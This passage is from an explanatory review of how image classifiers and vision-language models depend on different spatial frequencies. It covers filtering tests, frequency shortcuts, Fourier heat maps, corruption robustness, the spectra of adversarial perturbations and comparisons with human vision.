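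A network trained on the high part at $r = 12$ gets no training on broad patches of light or dark, but under the one-over-frequency-squared rule the low part, which contains them, holds almost 90% of the variation in an ordinary photograph. Rescaling widens the mismatch between training and test images. It stretches the faint high-frequency patterns to full contrast for training, so the same patterns appear in the test photographs at roughly a third of their training strength. A network could therefore have learned excellent rules for high-frequency images and still fail on the test photographs.

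Networks trained on the low-frequency part face a smaller change when tested on the original photographs, since low frequencies make up most of each photograph. The comparison therefore measures both how informative each part is and how closely it resembles the whole. A test on new high-frequency images would have separated the two, but the table doesn't include one. The networks trained on high-frequency images labelled 94% to 99% of those images correctly, but they could have memorised them.

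The low-frequency results are also odd. At $r = 16$ the low-frequency part keeps about 97% of the variation in brightness, yet the network trained on it scored 77.1% on the original images, compared with 85.6% for the standard network in the same study. Jo and Bengio's radial filter removed more of the variation, and their network lost barely one percentage point. The rescaling or the training recipe probably caused much of the drop, so these accuracies are a poor guide to how much information each band contains.

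### Which bands does an ordinary network use?

The study's best-known evidence comes from eight CIFAR-10 test images. Wang, Wu and colleagues showed a network trained on ordinary photographs three versions of each image: the whole image, its low-frequency part and its high-frequency part, split at $r = 12$. For all eight, the network labelled the whole image and the high-frequency part correctly but the low-frequency part wrongly. To a person, the low-frequency part looks much like the original, and the high-frequency part is barely visible.

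Eight chosen images are enough to show that a network with the whole spectrum available sometimes relies on the high frequencies so heavily that they determine its answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues also use them to support a formal claim that needs only one such image. If the network labels $\mathbf{x}$ correctly and its low-frequency part $\mathbf{x}_l$ differently, it can't be both accurate on that image and robust to every change as large as the distance between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}_l$. This follows directly from the definitions, but it doesn't show whether the network is robust to the much smaller changes in a typical adversarial perturbation.

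The eight images can't show how common the pattern is, and the paper gives no count. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Wang (2020) put the number at roughly 600 images, or 6% if they all come from the 10,000 test images. Some of these will be lucky guesses. Jo and Bengio's 200-layer network made about 1,800 extra errors on its low-pass images. If this network did the same and then guessed at random on the high-frequency parts, it would get about 180 of those right. Six hundred is well above that, but still a minority. For most photographs, a network trained on the originals gives the right label from the low frequencies alone, as happened with 77% of Jo and Bengio's radial images.

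Wang, Wu and colleagues repeated the search but split the images using singular value decomposition, which breaks an image into a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. They separated the strong patterns from the weak ones and found far fewer images that fitted their explanation. They take this to mean that the high frequencies contain more than random noise.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also tested object detection, where a network has to find and name every object in a scene. Detectors are scored by mean average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. A detector trained on ordinary photographs scored 35.6% on the originals, 27.5% on their low-frequency parts and 10.7% on their high-frequency parts. The researchers acknowledge that some of the loss is expected, since small objects blur until people can't identify them either. But in 1,684 of the 5,000 images,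 the detector did better on some objects after the high frequencies were removed, and the researchers could see no reason for this in the pictures.

In the blog post, Wang claims only that networks have no incentive to learn the low frequencies alone and may learn a mixture of low and high frequencies. Wang does not claim that networks have a built-in tendency to capture high frequencies.

How much a network learns from each frequency band may depend on its design. High-frequency patterns are faint, so a layer that boosts weak signals could make them easier to learn. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a common range during training, is such a layer. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that a network with batch normalisation learned much more from the high-frequency parts of images at $r = 4$ and $r = 8$ than one without it. When they trained on only the low-frequency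 parts, batch normalisation sped up learning least at the smallest radius, which is consistent with it working partly by balancing strong and weak signals.

### Removing one band at a time

To measure how much each frequency band matters, Abello trained networks on ordinary images, then deleted one ring of frequencies at a time from the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. Abello used five rings for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and ten for two datasets of larger images, 160 pixels wide. One was a version of ImageNet with its animal classes merged into nine groups, and the other was VGGFace2, a collection of faces labelled by identity.

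The rings are meant to be a fair comparison because each contains the same "energy", which Abello defines as amplitude rather than squared amplitude (power). If power follows the one-over-frequency-squared rule, the lowest of the five CIFAR-10 rings has a fifth of the total amplitude but about half of the variation in brightness. The third and fourth rings together have roughly a quarter of that variation.

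Yet removing the third and fourth rings reduced accuracy most on CIFAR-10, even though Abello describes deleting the fourth as barely noticeable to the eye. This suggests that networks trained on small photographs depend heavily on fine detail, and it is better evidence than the eight images because it covers the whole test set.

On SVHN, the second and third rings mattered most. The networks compare better with people on this dataset, since Abello notes that removing some of the lower rings confuses people about which digit they are looking at.

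The pattern did not hold for larger images. The lower rings mattered most for the ImageNet animals and also for faces, though in some cases the second ring mattered slightly more than the first for faces. Abello suggests that telling faces apart relies on somewhat higher frequencies than telling kinds of animal apart. The three families of convolutional network in the study lost different amounts of accuracy, but nearly the same rings mattered for each. Depth made little difference, as Jo and Bengio had also found. These results suggest that the preference comes from the images rather than the architecture.

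Abello also divided each fall in accuracy by the mean squared difference between the filtered and original images. The middle and higher rings scored highest on this measure in all four collections, so a change there does more damage for its size. Abello still thought "mid-frequency" bias was a better name than "high-frequency" bias. This measure shows where a small change is most harmful, whereas the raw fall in accuracy shows which information the network most needs. The two gave different results on the ImageNet animals.

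### The order of learning

Networks that end up using high frequencies learn to use low ones first. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested a network throughout training to see how many of its CIFAR-10 training images it could label from their low frequencies alone. After one pass through the data, it labelled around 40% of the images correctly from their waves of up to four cycles, and it learned to use finer detail later. *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (2022) reports the same order in the training gradients, which determine how each step of training changes the network. The gradients were concentrated at low frequencies early on, then shifted to middle and finally high frequencies over about 20 passes. Accuracy on new images rose fastest during the first 15 passes.

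An experiment by Wang, Wu and colleagues suggests that networks don't learn low frequencies first only because these are the strongest waves in a photograph. They trained a second network on the same images with randomly shuffled labels, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". This network took 300 passes instead of 100 to reach a similar accuracy on its training images, and it learned almost nothing that it could apply to the low-frequency parts at $r = 4$. The images still had the same strong low waves, but broad layout no longer predicted the labels, so the network had to tell individual pictures apart.

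They conjecture that networks learn low frequencies first because the link between these frequencies and the label holds across so many images that learning it reduces the error fastest. They support this with the table of networks trained on one frequency band and tested on the original images. For the reasons already given, that evidence is weak, and the results with shuffled labels support the conjecture better.

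### Image frequency and function frequency

Another common explanation is "spectral bias", the tendency of neural networks to learn low-frequency functions first. Here, frequency means response frequency, which is how fast a network's output changes as its input changes. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from image frequency, the spatial frequency of a picture, which is the sense used so far.

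The eight-pixel rows show that image frequency and response frequency can differ widely. The alternating sum that classified them relies entirely on the highest frequency such a row can hold, but it is a simple function because the score rises in a straight line as that wave gets stronger. The reverse is true of a rule that rounds the average brightness to a whole number and outputs "cat" if it is even and "dog" if it is odd. This rule uses only the average, which is the lowest image frequency, but its response frequency is very high because the output switches with every unit of brightness.

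In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman and colleagues (2018) studied response frequency by training networks to reproduce a known function made of several waves. The networks fitted the slower waves first, both when all the waves had equal amplitude and when amplitude increased with frequency from 0.1 to 1.

Spectral bias doesn't by itself predict that an image classifier will learn blurry shapes before fine detail, because a network with this bias could learn a smooth function of fine detail. In practice, though, the frequency of a network's response does seem to be related to the frequencies in the image. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) introduced ways to measure response frequency in real classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It found that these networks do have a spectral bias, and that the bias is sensitive to the low image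 frequencies common in photographs. Changes that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower ones close to the examples of each class.

### Frequency shortcuts in ImageNet networks

If a network learns whatever reduces its error fastest, it may rely on a few frequencies that identify a class well enough and learn little else about that class. Such a set of frequencies is called a frequency shortcut. Early searches for these shortcuts removed one frequency at a time and measured how much worse the network did on each class. This was slow and could miss frequencies that matter only in combination.

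Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, made the search practical for all 1,000 classes. Their method works from coarse to fine:

1. Divide the frequency grid into large patches and pick 60% of them at random. Repeat this hundreds of times to get a pool of candidate sets.
2. For each candidate, delete every other frequency from a sample of training images and measure the network's error on each class.
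3. Keep the best candidates for each class, divide them into smaller patches, and again pick 60% at random.

After six rounds, each class's map contains about 5% of all frequencies (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). One run took around nine days on a single processor, compared with an estimated 354 days for the older method.

The researchers then filtered each class's test images with its own map and recorded the true positive rate, the share of those images that the network still labelled correctly. A class counts as subject to a shortcut if the rate exceeds a chosen threshold. They tested two convolutional networks and two transformers. A transformer cuts an image into patches and lets information pass between any two of them. (One of the two, CCT, is a compact design that also has some convolutional layers.)

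| Network | Type | Classes above 10% | Classes above 50% | Classes above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Convolutional | 343 | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| ViT-b | Transformer | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| CCT | Transformer | 781 | 142 | 3 |

Shortcuts are thus common, but few are strong. For hundreds of classes, a network given only a twentieth of the frequencies picks the right label out of 1,000 more than 10% of the time, far above chance. It is right at least half the time for only 2% to 14% of classes. Both transformers had more of these shortcuts than the convolutional networks did.

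These counts depend heavily on the size of the map. If the search stops after three rounds, when a map still contains about 22% of the frequencies, ResNet18 exceeds 50% on 642 classes. With maps that large, as Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio point out, the filtered images look almost like the originals apart from some artefacts, so it would be strange to call reliance on those frequencies a shortcut.

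"Window screen" is the only class on which ResNet18 scores above 90% with filtered images. The network recognised 66% of ordinary pictures of window screens, but 94% when the pictures kept only a twentieth of their frequencies. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio infer that it relies mainly on a simple pattern and has failed to learn the class's other features. But a window screen is a fine regular mesh, which a few frequencies describe rather well, so that pattern may be close to what defines the class. The true positive rate also ignores false positives, so a network that labelled every filtered image a window screen would score 100%. This could matter here because an image reduced to scattered frequencies consists of overlapping stripes, which may look like a mesh whatever the original showed.

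A network's shortcut seems to be a kind of local pattern that many different sets of frequencies can produce, rather than a fixed list of frequencies. When the researchers ran the search five times on CIFAR-10, the maps for airplanes differed, but the filtered pictures all had similar stripes, at varying orientations, that matched lines in the airplanes.

### When shortcuts help and when they hurt

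The value of a shortcut on new images depends on whether they still contain it. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio compared classes with and without shortcuts on several variants of the ImageNet test set. ImageNet-v2 consists of new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, and ImageNet-C consists of the original test photographs with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage. On both, the networks did better on the classes with shortcuts. The shortcuts mostly correspond to textures, which these images largely retain.

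ImageNet-R contains cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions of 200 of the classes. On these images the networks did worse on the classes with shortcuts, the reverse of the earlier result. On ImageNet-Sketch, which has drawings of all 1,000 classes, they did about equally well on both groups. A cartoon of a dugong has a dugong's outline but not the texture of its skin, so a network that identifies dugongs by that texture has nothing to identify it by. When the researchers filtered the renditions and sketches with the class maps, the networks recognised far fewer of them than of the filtered photographs, which supports this explanation.

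The reversal on cartoons is the most informative part of the comparison. Classes with shortcuts were already easier on the ordinary ImageNet test, which could be the only reason they lead on ImageNet-v2. That is a much weaker explanation for why the same classes fall behind on cartoons.

A network can learn shortcuts and still learn other features. CCT had the most shortcuts and about the same accuracy as ResNet50 on ordinary photographs (80.6% and 80.1%), but it was more accurate on the damaged photographs of ImageNet-C (57.7% and 48.9%). For its strongest shortcut classes, it also did better on full images than on filtered ones, so it was using other information as well. The comparison shows that a network with many shortcuts can still cope relatively well with damaged images, but it can't show that shortcuts caused CCT's advantage, because the two networks differ in many other ways.

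Networks can also learn shortcuts from low frequencies, and these can lower accuracy even on ordinary test images. Şirin and colleagues studied tasks that require recognising textures, including those of tissue under a microscope, fabrics and types of ground. Networks trained on these images based most of their decisions on a few of the lowest frequencies, which carry shading and camera effects. When the researchers deleted those frequencies from the training and test images, accuracy rose by up to 10%. The networks had relied on cues that were easier to learn but less useful than the fine texture.

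Light artificial fog, which mainly disturbs low frequencies, cut the accuracy of the unfiltered networks by as much as 70%. Deleting the lowest frequencies recovered up to 40%. A slight blur, which removes fine detail, hardly affected these networks because they made little use of that detail.

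## Adding noise one frequency at a time, and the frequencies of adversarial perturbations

Filtering tests remove frequencies from an image. Researchers can also leave the image's own frequencies in place, add a wave of a single frequency, and check whether the network still gives the right label. A network can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

The toy classifier that labels a row of eight pixels "cat" or "dog" by its alternating sum can only guess once the fast wave is removed, but adding a modest fast wave doesn't change its answer. If we add one of height 5 to a "cat" row, with either sign, the sum changes from 80 to 120 or 40, and the answer is still "cat".

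Conversely, suppose none of the training rows contained a fast wave. Training would then do little to reduce the classifier's response to that wave, since the response never caused an error. If new rows also lack the wave, filtering it out would change nothing, but adding it could change the classifier's answer.

The two tests also change the image by different amounts. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) treats removing a frequency band as a perturbation whose size equals the strength of the image's content in that band. Under the one-over-frequency-squared rule for power in photographs, a wave of one cycle per image has about ten times the amplitude of a wave of ten cycles, so removing it changes the picture ten times as much. An added wave can have the same amplitude at every frequency, which makes it small relative to the image's own content at one cycle and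 large relative to it at ten.

### The Fourier heat map

A Fourier heat map shows how often a network errs when a single wave disturbs its input. Yin and colleagues make one as follows:

1. Choose a frequency, given by a number of cycles across and down the image, and build a wave $U_{i,j}$ that contains only that frequency. Scale it so that its squared pixel values add up to 1.
2. Multiply the wave by a fixed strength $v$ and a random sign $r$ (+1 or −1), and add it to each colour channel of a test image: $\widetilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$.
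3. Record the network's error rate over many test images.
4. Repeat for every frequency, and plot the error rates as a grid of colours with the lowest frequencies in the middle.

They set the strength to 4 for CIFAR-10 and 15.7 for ImageNet. If each colour channel gets a wave of that strength, as the formula suggests, a typical pixel changes by 12.5% of the brightness range on CIFAR-10 (4/32) and 7% on ImageNet (15.7/224). A person would usually see a wave that strong. The test therefore adds a visible pattern to a picture that should stay recognisable, so it has little to do with imperceptible changes.

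Some researchers add random noise from a whole band of frequencies instead of a single wave. *The Shape of Events* (2026) does this with ImageNet photographs, and describes the low-frequency noise as a gentle change in brightness across the picture and the high-frequency noise as fine grain. Other researchers still use heat maps, as *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) does to compare CIFAR-10 networks after pruning, which deletes most of a network's weights.

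Yin and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained network made many errors when they added waves to the images at any but the lowest frequencies, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some waves cut ImageNet accuracy from 76% to below 30%, and at a strength of 24 some cut it to below 10%. Yin and colleagues say the altered images keep their meaning and print two examples, but they did not test this with people.

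The ImageNet map shows only the central 63-by-63 square of the frequency grid, which contains 8% of the frequencies in a 224-pixel image and stops at 31 cycles per image across or down. "All but the lowest frequencies" therefore refers only to frequencies within this low range.

In Yin and colleagues' filtering experiments, deleting the lowest frequencies hurt accuracy most. The contrast with added noise is largely due to the size of the change. A weak wave hardly disturbs the strong low-frequency content of a photograph, but a filter removes that content entirely.

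### Better on noise, worse on fog

If a network's errors depend on which frequencies it uses, training that shifts it towards low frequencies should reduce its errors on some kinds of image damage and increase them on others. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage to the CIFAR-10 test images, each at five levels of severity.

Gaussian noise changes every pixel independently and at random. It has equal power at all frequencies, so it masks the faint high frequencies of a photograph and barely affects the strong low ones. A network trained on noisy images should therefore learn to depend less on fine detail. In the heat map of one such network, errors fell sharply at the higher frequencies and rose slightly at the very lowest. Adversarial training had a similar effect.

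The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities for each kind of damage. The last column averages all 15 kinds. AutoAugment is a learned mixture of image transformations, used here without its brightness and contrast changes.

| Training | Undamaged | Speckle noise | Gaussian blur | Fog | Contrast change | All damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96 | 70 | 73 | 90 | 82 | 77 |
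| Gaussian noise | 94 | 92 | 79 | 72 | 57 | 83 |
| Adversarial | 87 | 82 | 82 | 73 | 77 | 81 |
| Low-pass filter at the input | 92 | 75 | 89 | 82 | 69 | 83 |
| AutoAugment | 97 | 81 | 88 | 95 | 95 | 86 |

Noise training raised accuracy on speckle noise from 70% to 92%, but lowered it on fog from 90% to 72% and on contrast change from 82% to 57%. Fog mostly disturbs low frequencies, so the frequency explanation predicts this pattern.

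The network with a low-pass filter is better evidence for that explanation, because it never trained on noise. The filter only removed high frequencies, and this network too did better on speckle noise and blur and worse on fog and contrast. In the reverse test, on ImageNet, a mild high-pass filter raised accuracy on fog from 57% to 65% and on contrast change from 44% to 49%, but lowered it on Gaussian noise from 45% to 40%. The reversal was only partial on CIFAR-10, where a high-pass filter lowered accuracy on every kind of damage, though usually less when the damage was mainly low-frequency.

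The explanation fits contrast changes less well. Lowering the contrast shrinks every wave in the image by the same proportion, except for the average brightness. Yin and colleagues count this as low-frequency damage because most of what it removes is low-frequency, but the balance between the frequencies stays the same.

The trade-off does not always hold. AutoAugment improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 kinds of damage, including both noise and fog, though its heat map still had some frequencies at which it did worse than the ordinary network. *FastDINOv2* (2025) reports similarly mixed results for a transformer trained on unlabelled images, where a new training schedule made it more robust at low-to-middle frequencies and more vulnerable in the middle-to-high range.

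### A prediction that failed

If only a corruption's frequencies mattered, a network could learn to withstand fog by training on noise with the same spectrum. To test this, Yin and colleagues measured how strongly fog changes each frequency of an image on average, and generated random noise with those strengths. They added this "fog noise" to the training images and tested the network on the fog images in CIFAR-10-C.

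The network's accuracy on foggy images fell at every severity, from 96% to 91% for the lightest fog and from 74% to 46% for the heaviest, even though its heat map had improved at the low frequencies. A network can therefore become more robust to individual low-frequency waves while becoming less robust to fog, which consists mostly of low-frequency changes.

Photographs hold most of their power at low frequencies, so Yin and colleagues suspect that a network can ignore the high frequencies but not the low ones. Another possible reason is that fog noise copies only the strength of each wave in fog, not how the waves line up. Real fog forms coherent patches that wash out the contrast beneath them, and random waves of the same strengths do not. Either way, a heat map is a poor guide to how a network will handle low-frequency damage more complicated than a single wave.

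### Does noise training help with filtered images?

Yin and colleagues propose that noise training makes a network "invariant to high frequency information". If so, removing that information with a low-pass filter should hardly affect the network's output.

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) ran this test in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, using a 50-layer residual network and the same kind of circular mask that Jo and Bengio used. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

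| Training | Unfiltered | Up to 11 cycles kept | Up to 7 cycles kept | Up to 5 cycles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 78.1 | 24.9 | 18.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 94.5 | 84.4 | 32.4 | 19.5 |
| Adversarial | 81.6 | 80.2 | 76.1 | 67.5 |

The ordinary network lost 16.8 points at a radius of 11, close to the 18.15 points in Jo and Bengio's experiment at the same radius, so another group has replicated their result.

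Noise training raised accuracy by 6.3 points at a radius of 11, by 7.5 at 7 and by 0.9 at 5, so the network still failed on most of the more strongly filtered images. On a 25-class subset of ImageNet, noise training lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 36.7% when the images kept only waves of up to 20 cycles. So a network can cope with added high-frequency noise and still depend on the image's own high frequencies. One likely reason is that noise hides only the faintest detail, so the network can still use strong edges.

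Adversarial training did make the CIFAR-10 network much less dependent on fine detail, but it lowered accuracy on unfiltered images by 13 points. Two training methods with similar heat maps can therefore give very different results when a filter removes part of the image.

### Why single waves disturb convolutional networks

Adding a single-frequency wave to an image is very disruptive to networks. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, trace this effect to convolution itself.

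The filter (1, −1), which subtracts from each pixel the one before it, is about the simplest case:

$$y[n] = x[n] - x[n-1]$$

For the first pixel, "the one before" is the last pixel, as if the row were a ring. The filter gives zero everywhere on a row of constant brightness. It doubles the height of the fastest wave, turning 10, −10, 10, −10 and so on into 20, −20, 20, −20, because each pixel's neighbour has the opposite sign.

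Every other wave also keeps its frequency and changes only in height and position. The factor by which its height changes is the filter's gain. For a wave of $k$ cycles in a row of eight pixels, the gain of this filter is $2\sin(\pi k/8)$:

| Cycles in the row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 1.85 | 2 |

If a row contains a slow wave of height 40 and a fast wave of height 10, the filter changes the slow wave's height to about 31 and the fast wave's to 20. The slow wave goes from four times as high as the fast one to only about one and a half times as high.

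Now suppose we want the input of a given total strength that produces the strongest output. Any input is a sum of waves, and the filter treats each one separately, so with $g(k)$ for the gain

$$\sum_n y[n]^2 = \sum_k g(k)^2\,\big|\mathcal{F}(x)[k]\big|^2 \;\le\; g_{\max}^2 \sum_k \big|\mathcal{F}(x)[k]\big|^2$$

For a given input strength, the output is strongest when the input is a single wave at the frequency with the highest gain.

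Stacking layers does not change this, because their gains multiply. After five layers of the (1, −1) filter, the fast wave is 32 times its original height and the slow wave is about a quarter of its original height. With several colour channels, the most amplified input is still one wave, with a particular strength and phase in each channel. Tsuzuku and Sato prove that the result also holds with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and with batch normalisation as applied after training.

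The argument doesn't establish which frequency is the dangerous one, because that depends on the weights that training produces. For example, the filter (1, 1), which adds neighbouring pixels, has its highest gain for constant brightness and zero gain for the fastest wave.

Real networks break several of the assumptions:

- Their edges do not wrap around. Most networks pad the border of an image with zeros.
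- They put a non-linear function after most layers, commonly one that sets negative values to zero. It creates new frequencies from old ones, so the waves no longer stay separate.
- They shrink the image between layers. Keeping every second pixel of the row turns the fast wave into constant brightness, so the network can no longer tell the two apart. Tsuzuku and Sato show that the most amplified input is then a mixture of a few waves instead of one.
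- Many use max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch and also mixes frequencies.

Even in a perfectly linear network, the result describes how much the internal signal changes, and a large change does not always alter the label. The theory gives a reason to expect single waves to cause errors, but only experiments can show whether they do in practice.

Tsuzuku and Sato measured how often adding a wave to an image changed a network's label when each pixel's brightness could change by at most about 4% of the full range. On CIFAR-10, the most disruptive wave changed the labels of 82% of images for a wide residual network and 51% for a DenseNet, another convolutional design. Random noise with the same limit changed 8% and 5%, respectively. On ImageNet, one wave changed between 35% and 50% of the labels in four networks, compared with 8% to 12% for random noise.

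Part of that difference arises because the researchers picked the worst wave but not the worst noise. But they also tried changing one pixel at a time, by as much as its brightness allowed. On CIFAR-10 such a change can have about the same total strength as the wave, yet it almost never altered the label, whichever pixel they chose. For one network, however, no single wave had any effect on house numbers.

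Fully connected networks, which have no convolution, mostly lacked these sensitive frequencies. This supports the idea that architecture is partly responsible for them. A heat map may therefore show a convolutional network reacting strongly to a wave because its layers amplify it, even if the network doesn't use that frequency to tell dogs from cats.

The training images seem to determine which frequencies a network is most sensitive to. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) studies a simple convolutional network whose response to a pure wave follows directly from its weights. After training on CIFAR-10, the network was most sensitive to frequencies that form a diamond in the frequency grid. After training on artificial fractal images, they formed a ring. In both cases the theory roughly predicted the shape from the images' power spectrum.

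Krishnamachari and colleagues found a similar dependence in ordinary networks. They calculated how fast a network's error changes as each pixel changes, took the Fourier transform of the result, and added up the power in each ring of frequencies. The same residual design was most sensitive to high frequencies after training on CIFAR-10, to middle ones on ImageNet and to low ones on SVHN. (Outer rings contain more frequencies, so adding up the power favours high ones somewhat. But tests with added waves gave the same order for CIFAR-10 and SVHN.)

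### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

Many researchers have thought that adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency. Several therefore proposed JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, as a defence. The idea also fits Jo and Bengio's view that perturbations work by destroying superficial cues.

Yin and colleagues computed adversarial perturbations for every test image and averaged their spectra. For an ordinarily trained network, the perturbations' power was spread about evenly over the frequency grid, so they were high-frequency only in comparison with photographs. In an image 32 pixels wide, an even spread puts 63% of the power beyond 11 cycles per image, compared with about 15% for a photograph whose power falls as one over frequency squared. For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations were mostly low-frequency, with a spectrum like that of the photographs.

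They also point out that a perturbation's frequencies depend on the method used to compute it, and that their heat map has no safe region outside the very lowest frequencies. They did not expect compression to work as a defence, because removing the high frequencies would leave plenty of others that could be used to fool the network. They thought a search restricted to low frequencies would easily find errors.

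The evidence for that last prediction is mixed. Krishnamachari and colleagues cite experiments by Sharma and colleagues (2019) in which low-frequency perturbations did not easily fool ordinary ImageNet networks, but did fool adversarially trained ones in some settings. Krishnamachari and colleagues explain both findings by saying that ordinary ImageNet networks are most sensitive to middle and high frequencies, and adversarially trained ones to low frequencies.

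They found that the spectrum of the perturbations closely matched the sensitivity of the network under attack, whatever the dataset or training method. As they acknowledge, this is close to inevitable, because the usual attacks change the image in whatever direction raises the error fastest, and the sensitivity measure is the spectrum of that same direction. The match is good evidence that adversarial perturbations have no characteristic frequency independent of the network, but the two spectra are hardly independent measurements.

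### Convolutional networks and transformers

In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked which frequencies of an adversarial perturbation reduce a network's accuracy. They passed ordinary and adversarial versions of the same images through a low-pass filter, raised its cut-off step by step, and compared the network's accuracy on the two versions.

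Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary and adversarial images when the filter let through only low frequencies. As the filter let through more, accuracy on the ordinary images kept rising, while accuracy on the adversarial images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero, so the damage came from the middle and high frequencies. For transformers, accuracy on the two kinds of images already differed by 10 to 20 points at low frequencies, and the gap widened quickly through the middle frequencies. The pattern held on two other small-image datasets and for four ways of computing the perturbations.

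Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering out the middle and high frequencies is an effective way to make convolutional networks less vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. But accuracy peaked at 40%, a modest success for networks that usually label well over 90% of these photographs correctly. The test also used perturbations computed against the unfiltered network, and an attacker who knew about the filter could target the frequencies it lets through.

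It is too early to say that convolutional networks are vulnerable at high frequencies and transformers at low ones. Krishnamachari and colleagues found the opposite tendency. Their transformer, trained on ImageNet, was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while several convolutional networks became less sensitive towards the high end. The two studies used different images and measures. One measure was where accuracy starts to fall as the filter opens, and the other was how the network responds to a very small change in the full image.

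The dataset could account for some of the disagreement. In a side analysis, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compared the spectra of perturbations against ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. The ImageNet network, a transformer, relied less on high frequencies than the CIFAR-10 one. It relied more on middle frequencies than the two other ImageNet models, one adversarially trained and one built on an image generator. The analysis covers only a few models, but its result agrees with the order that Krishnamachari and colleagues found.

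What counts as "high" or "middle" also depends on the size of the image, as it did for Jo and Bengio's radial filter. Krishnamachari and colleagues divide the range into three equal parts, so "high" starts at about 11 cycles per image on CIFAR-10, while "low" runs up to 37 cycles in a 224-pixel photograph. If a CIFAR-10 network and an ImageNet network used the same features of a dog, at 12 cycles per image, the first would count as high-frequency and the second as low-frequency. Some of the difference between the datasets may come only from these definitions.

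### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in words, so researchers can test them much as vision scientists test people.

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2025) gave eight open models patches of noise, each limited to a narrow band of frequencies, and asked whether the image contained a pattern. They raised the contrast until a model answered "yes" half the time. Sensitivity is one divided by that contrast, so a model that reaches this point at 2% contrast has a sensitivity of 50.

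In people, sensitivity peaks at around 4 to 6 cycles per degree of visual angle, which would be 16 to 24 cycles per image for these patches. Correlations between the models' curves and the human curve ranged from 0.31 to 0.86, and no model matched the human curve in both shape and height. The models' answers also changed with the wording of the question, substantially for some models. A "yes" threshold partly depends on how readily a model says yes, so the curves only roughly estimate what the models can detect.

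The researchers then had two of the models, both from the InternVL3 family, classify photographs from ten easy ImageNet classes. Before classification, the researchers either weakened one frequency band or added noise in it, adjusting the strength so that the total change to the pixels was the same for every band. This removes the difference in the size of the change that complicates most comparisons between adding noise and deleting frequencies.

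Whether the researchers added noise or removed content, accuracy fell most in the frequency bands where each model had been most sensitive to faint patterns. Adding noise did more harm than removing content. The researchers note that the noise was also easier to see, because it is unrelated to the picture, whereas removal only weakens what is already there. This agreement between the tests is encouraging, but it comes from two related models that the researchers chose because their sensitivity had a clear peak.

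Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, studied much subtler changes, which they judged imperceptible even under magnification. They tested five models on ten collections of real and computer-generated images. Changes at high frequencies shifted the models' ratings of how real a picture looked, and changes in a narrow middle band altered their captions.

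The main model's average ratings shifted by between 0.09 and 0.72 points on a ten-point scale, depending on the collection, and most of these shifts were modest. The share of one set of everyday photographs that it judged to be real fell from 91.6% to 91.0%. The largest effect was on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the share fell from 89% to 72%. The researchers selected the changes for their effect on the model, so arbitrary changes of the same size would probably affect it less.

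Vice and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is "fundamentally tied to low-level image structure rather than high-level semantics". The ratings are weak support for such a broad claim. Image generators can leave traces at high frequencies, so fine detail is relevant evidence of whether a picture is real, even if it is easy to tamper with. The captions are a better test, because an imperceptible change should not alter what a picture shows. The main model's captions moved by 0.05 to 0.26 on average, on a scale where 0 means that two captions have the same meaning. That measure does not distinguish a caption that names the wrong object from one that describes the right object in less detail.

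## People and networks tested on the same filtered and noisy images

Jo and Bengio compared networks with people in their argument, but they measured only the networks. A year later, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) measured both in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They degraded photographs in twelve ways, including low-pass and high-pass filtering, and collected 82,880 answers from people in a laboratory.

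### How well people recognise blurred photographs

Each picture belonged to one of 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and chair. ImageNet's own classes include over a hundred breeds of dog, which few people could tell apart. A picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, a pattern of noise replaced it, and the observer had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The researchers used the brief glimpse and the noise to limit feedback between brain areas, because the networks process an image in a single forward pass.

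For the low-pass test, six observers saw greyscale photographs at eight levels of Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The standard deviation $\sigma$, in pixels, sets how far the averaging reaches. In an image 224 pixels wide, the blur multiplies the height of a wave of $k$ cycles by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2k^2/224^2}$$

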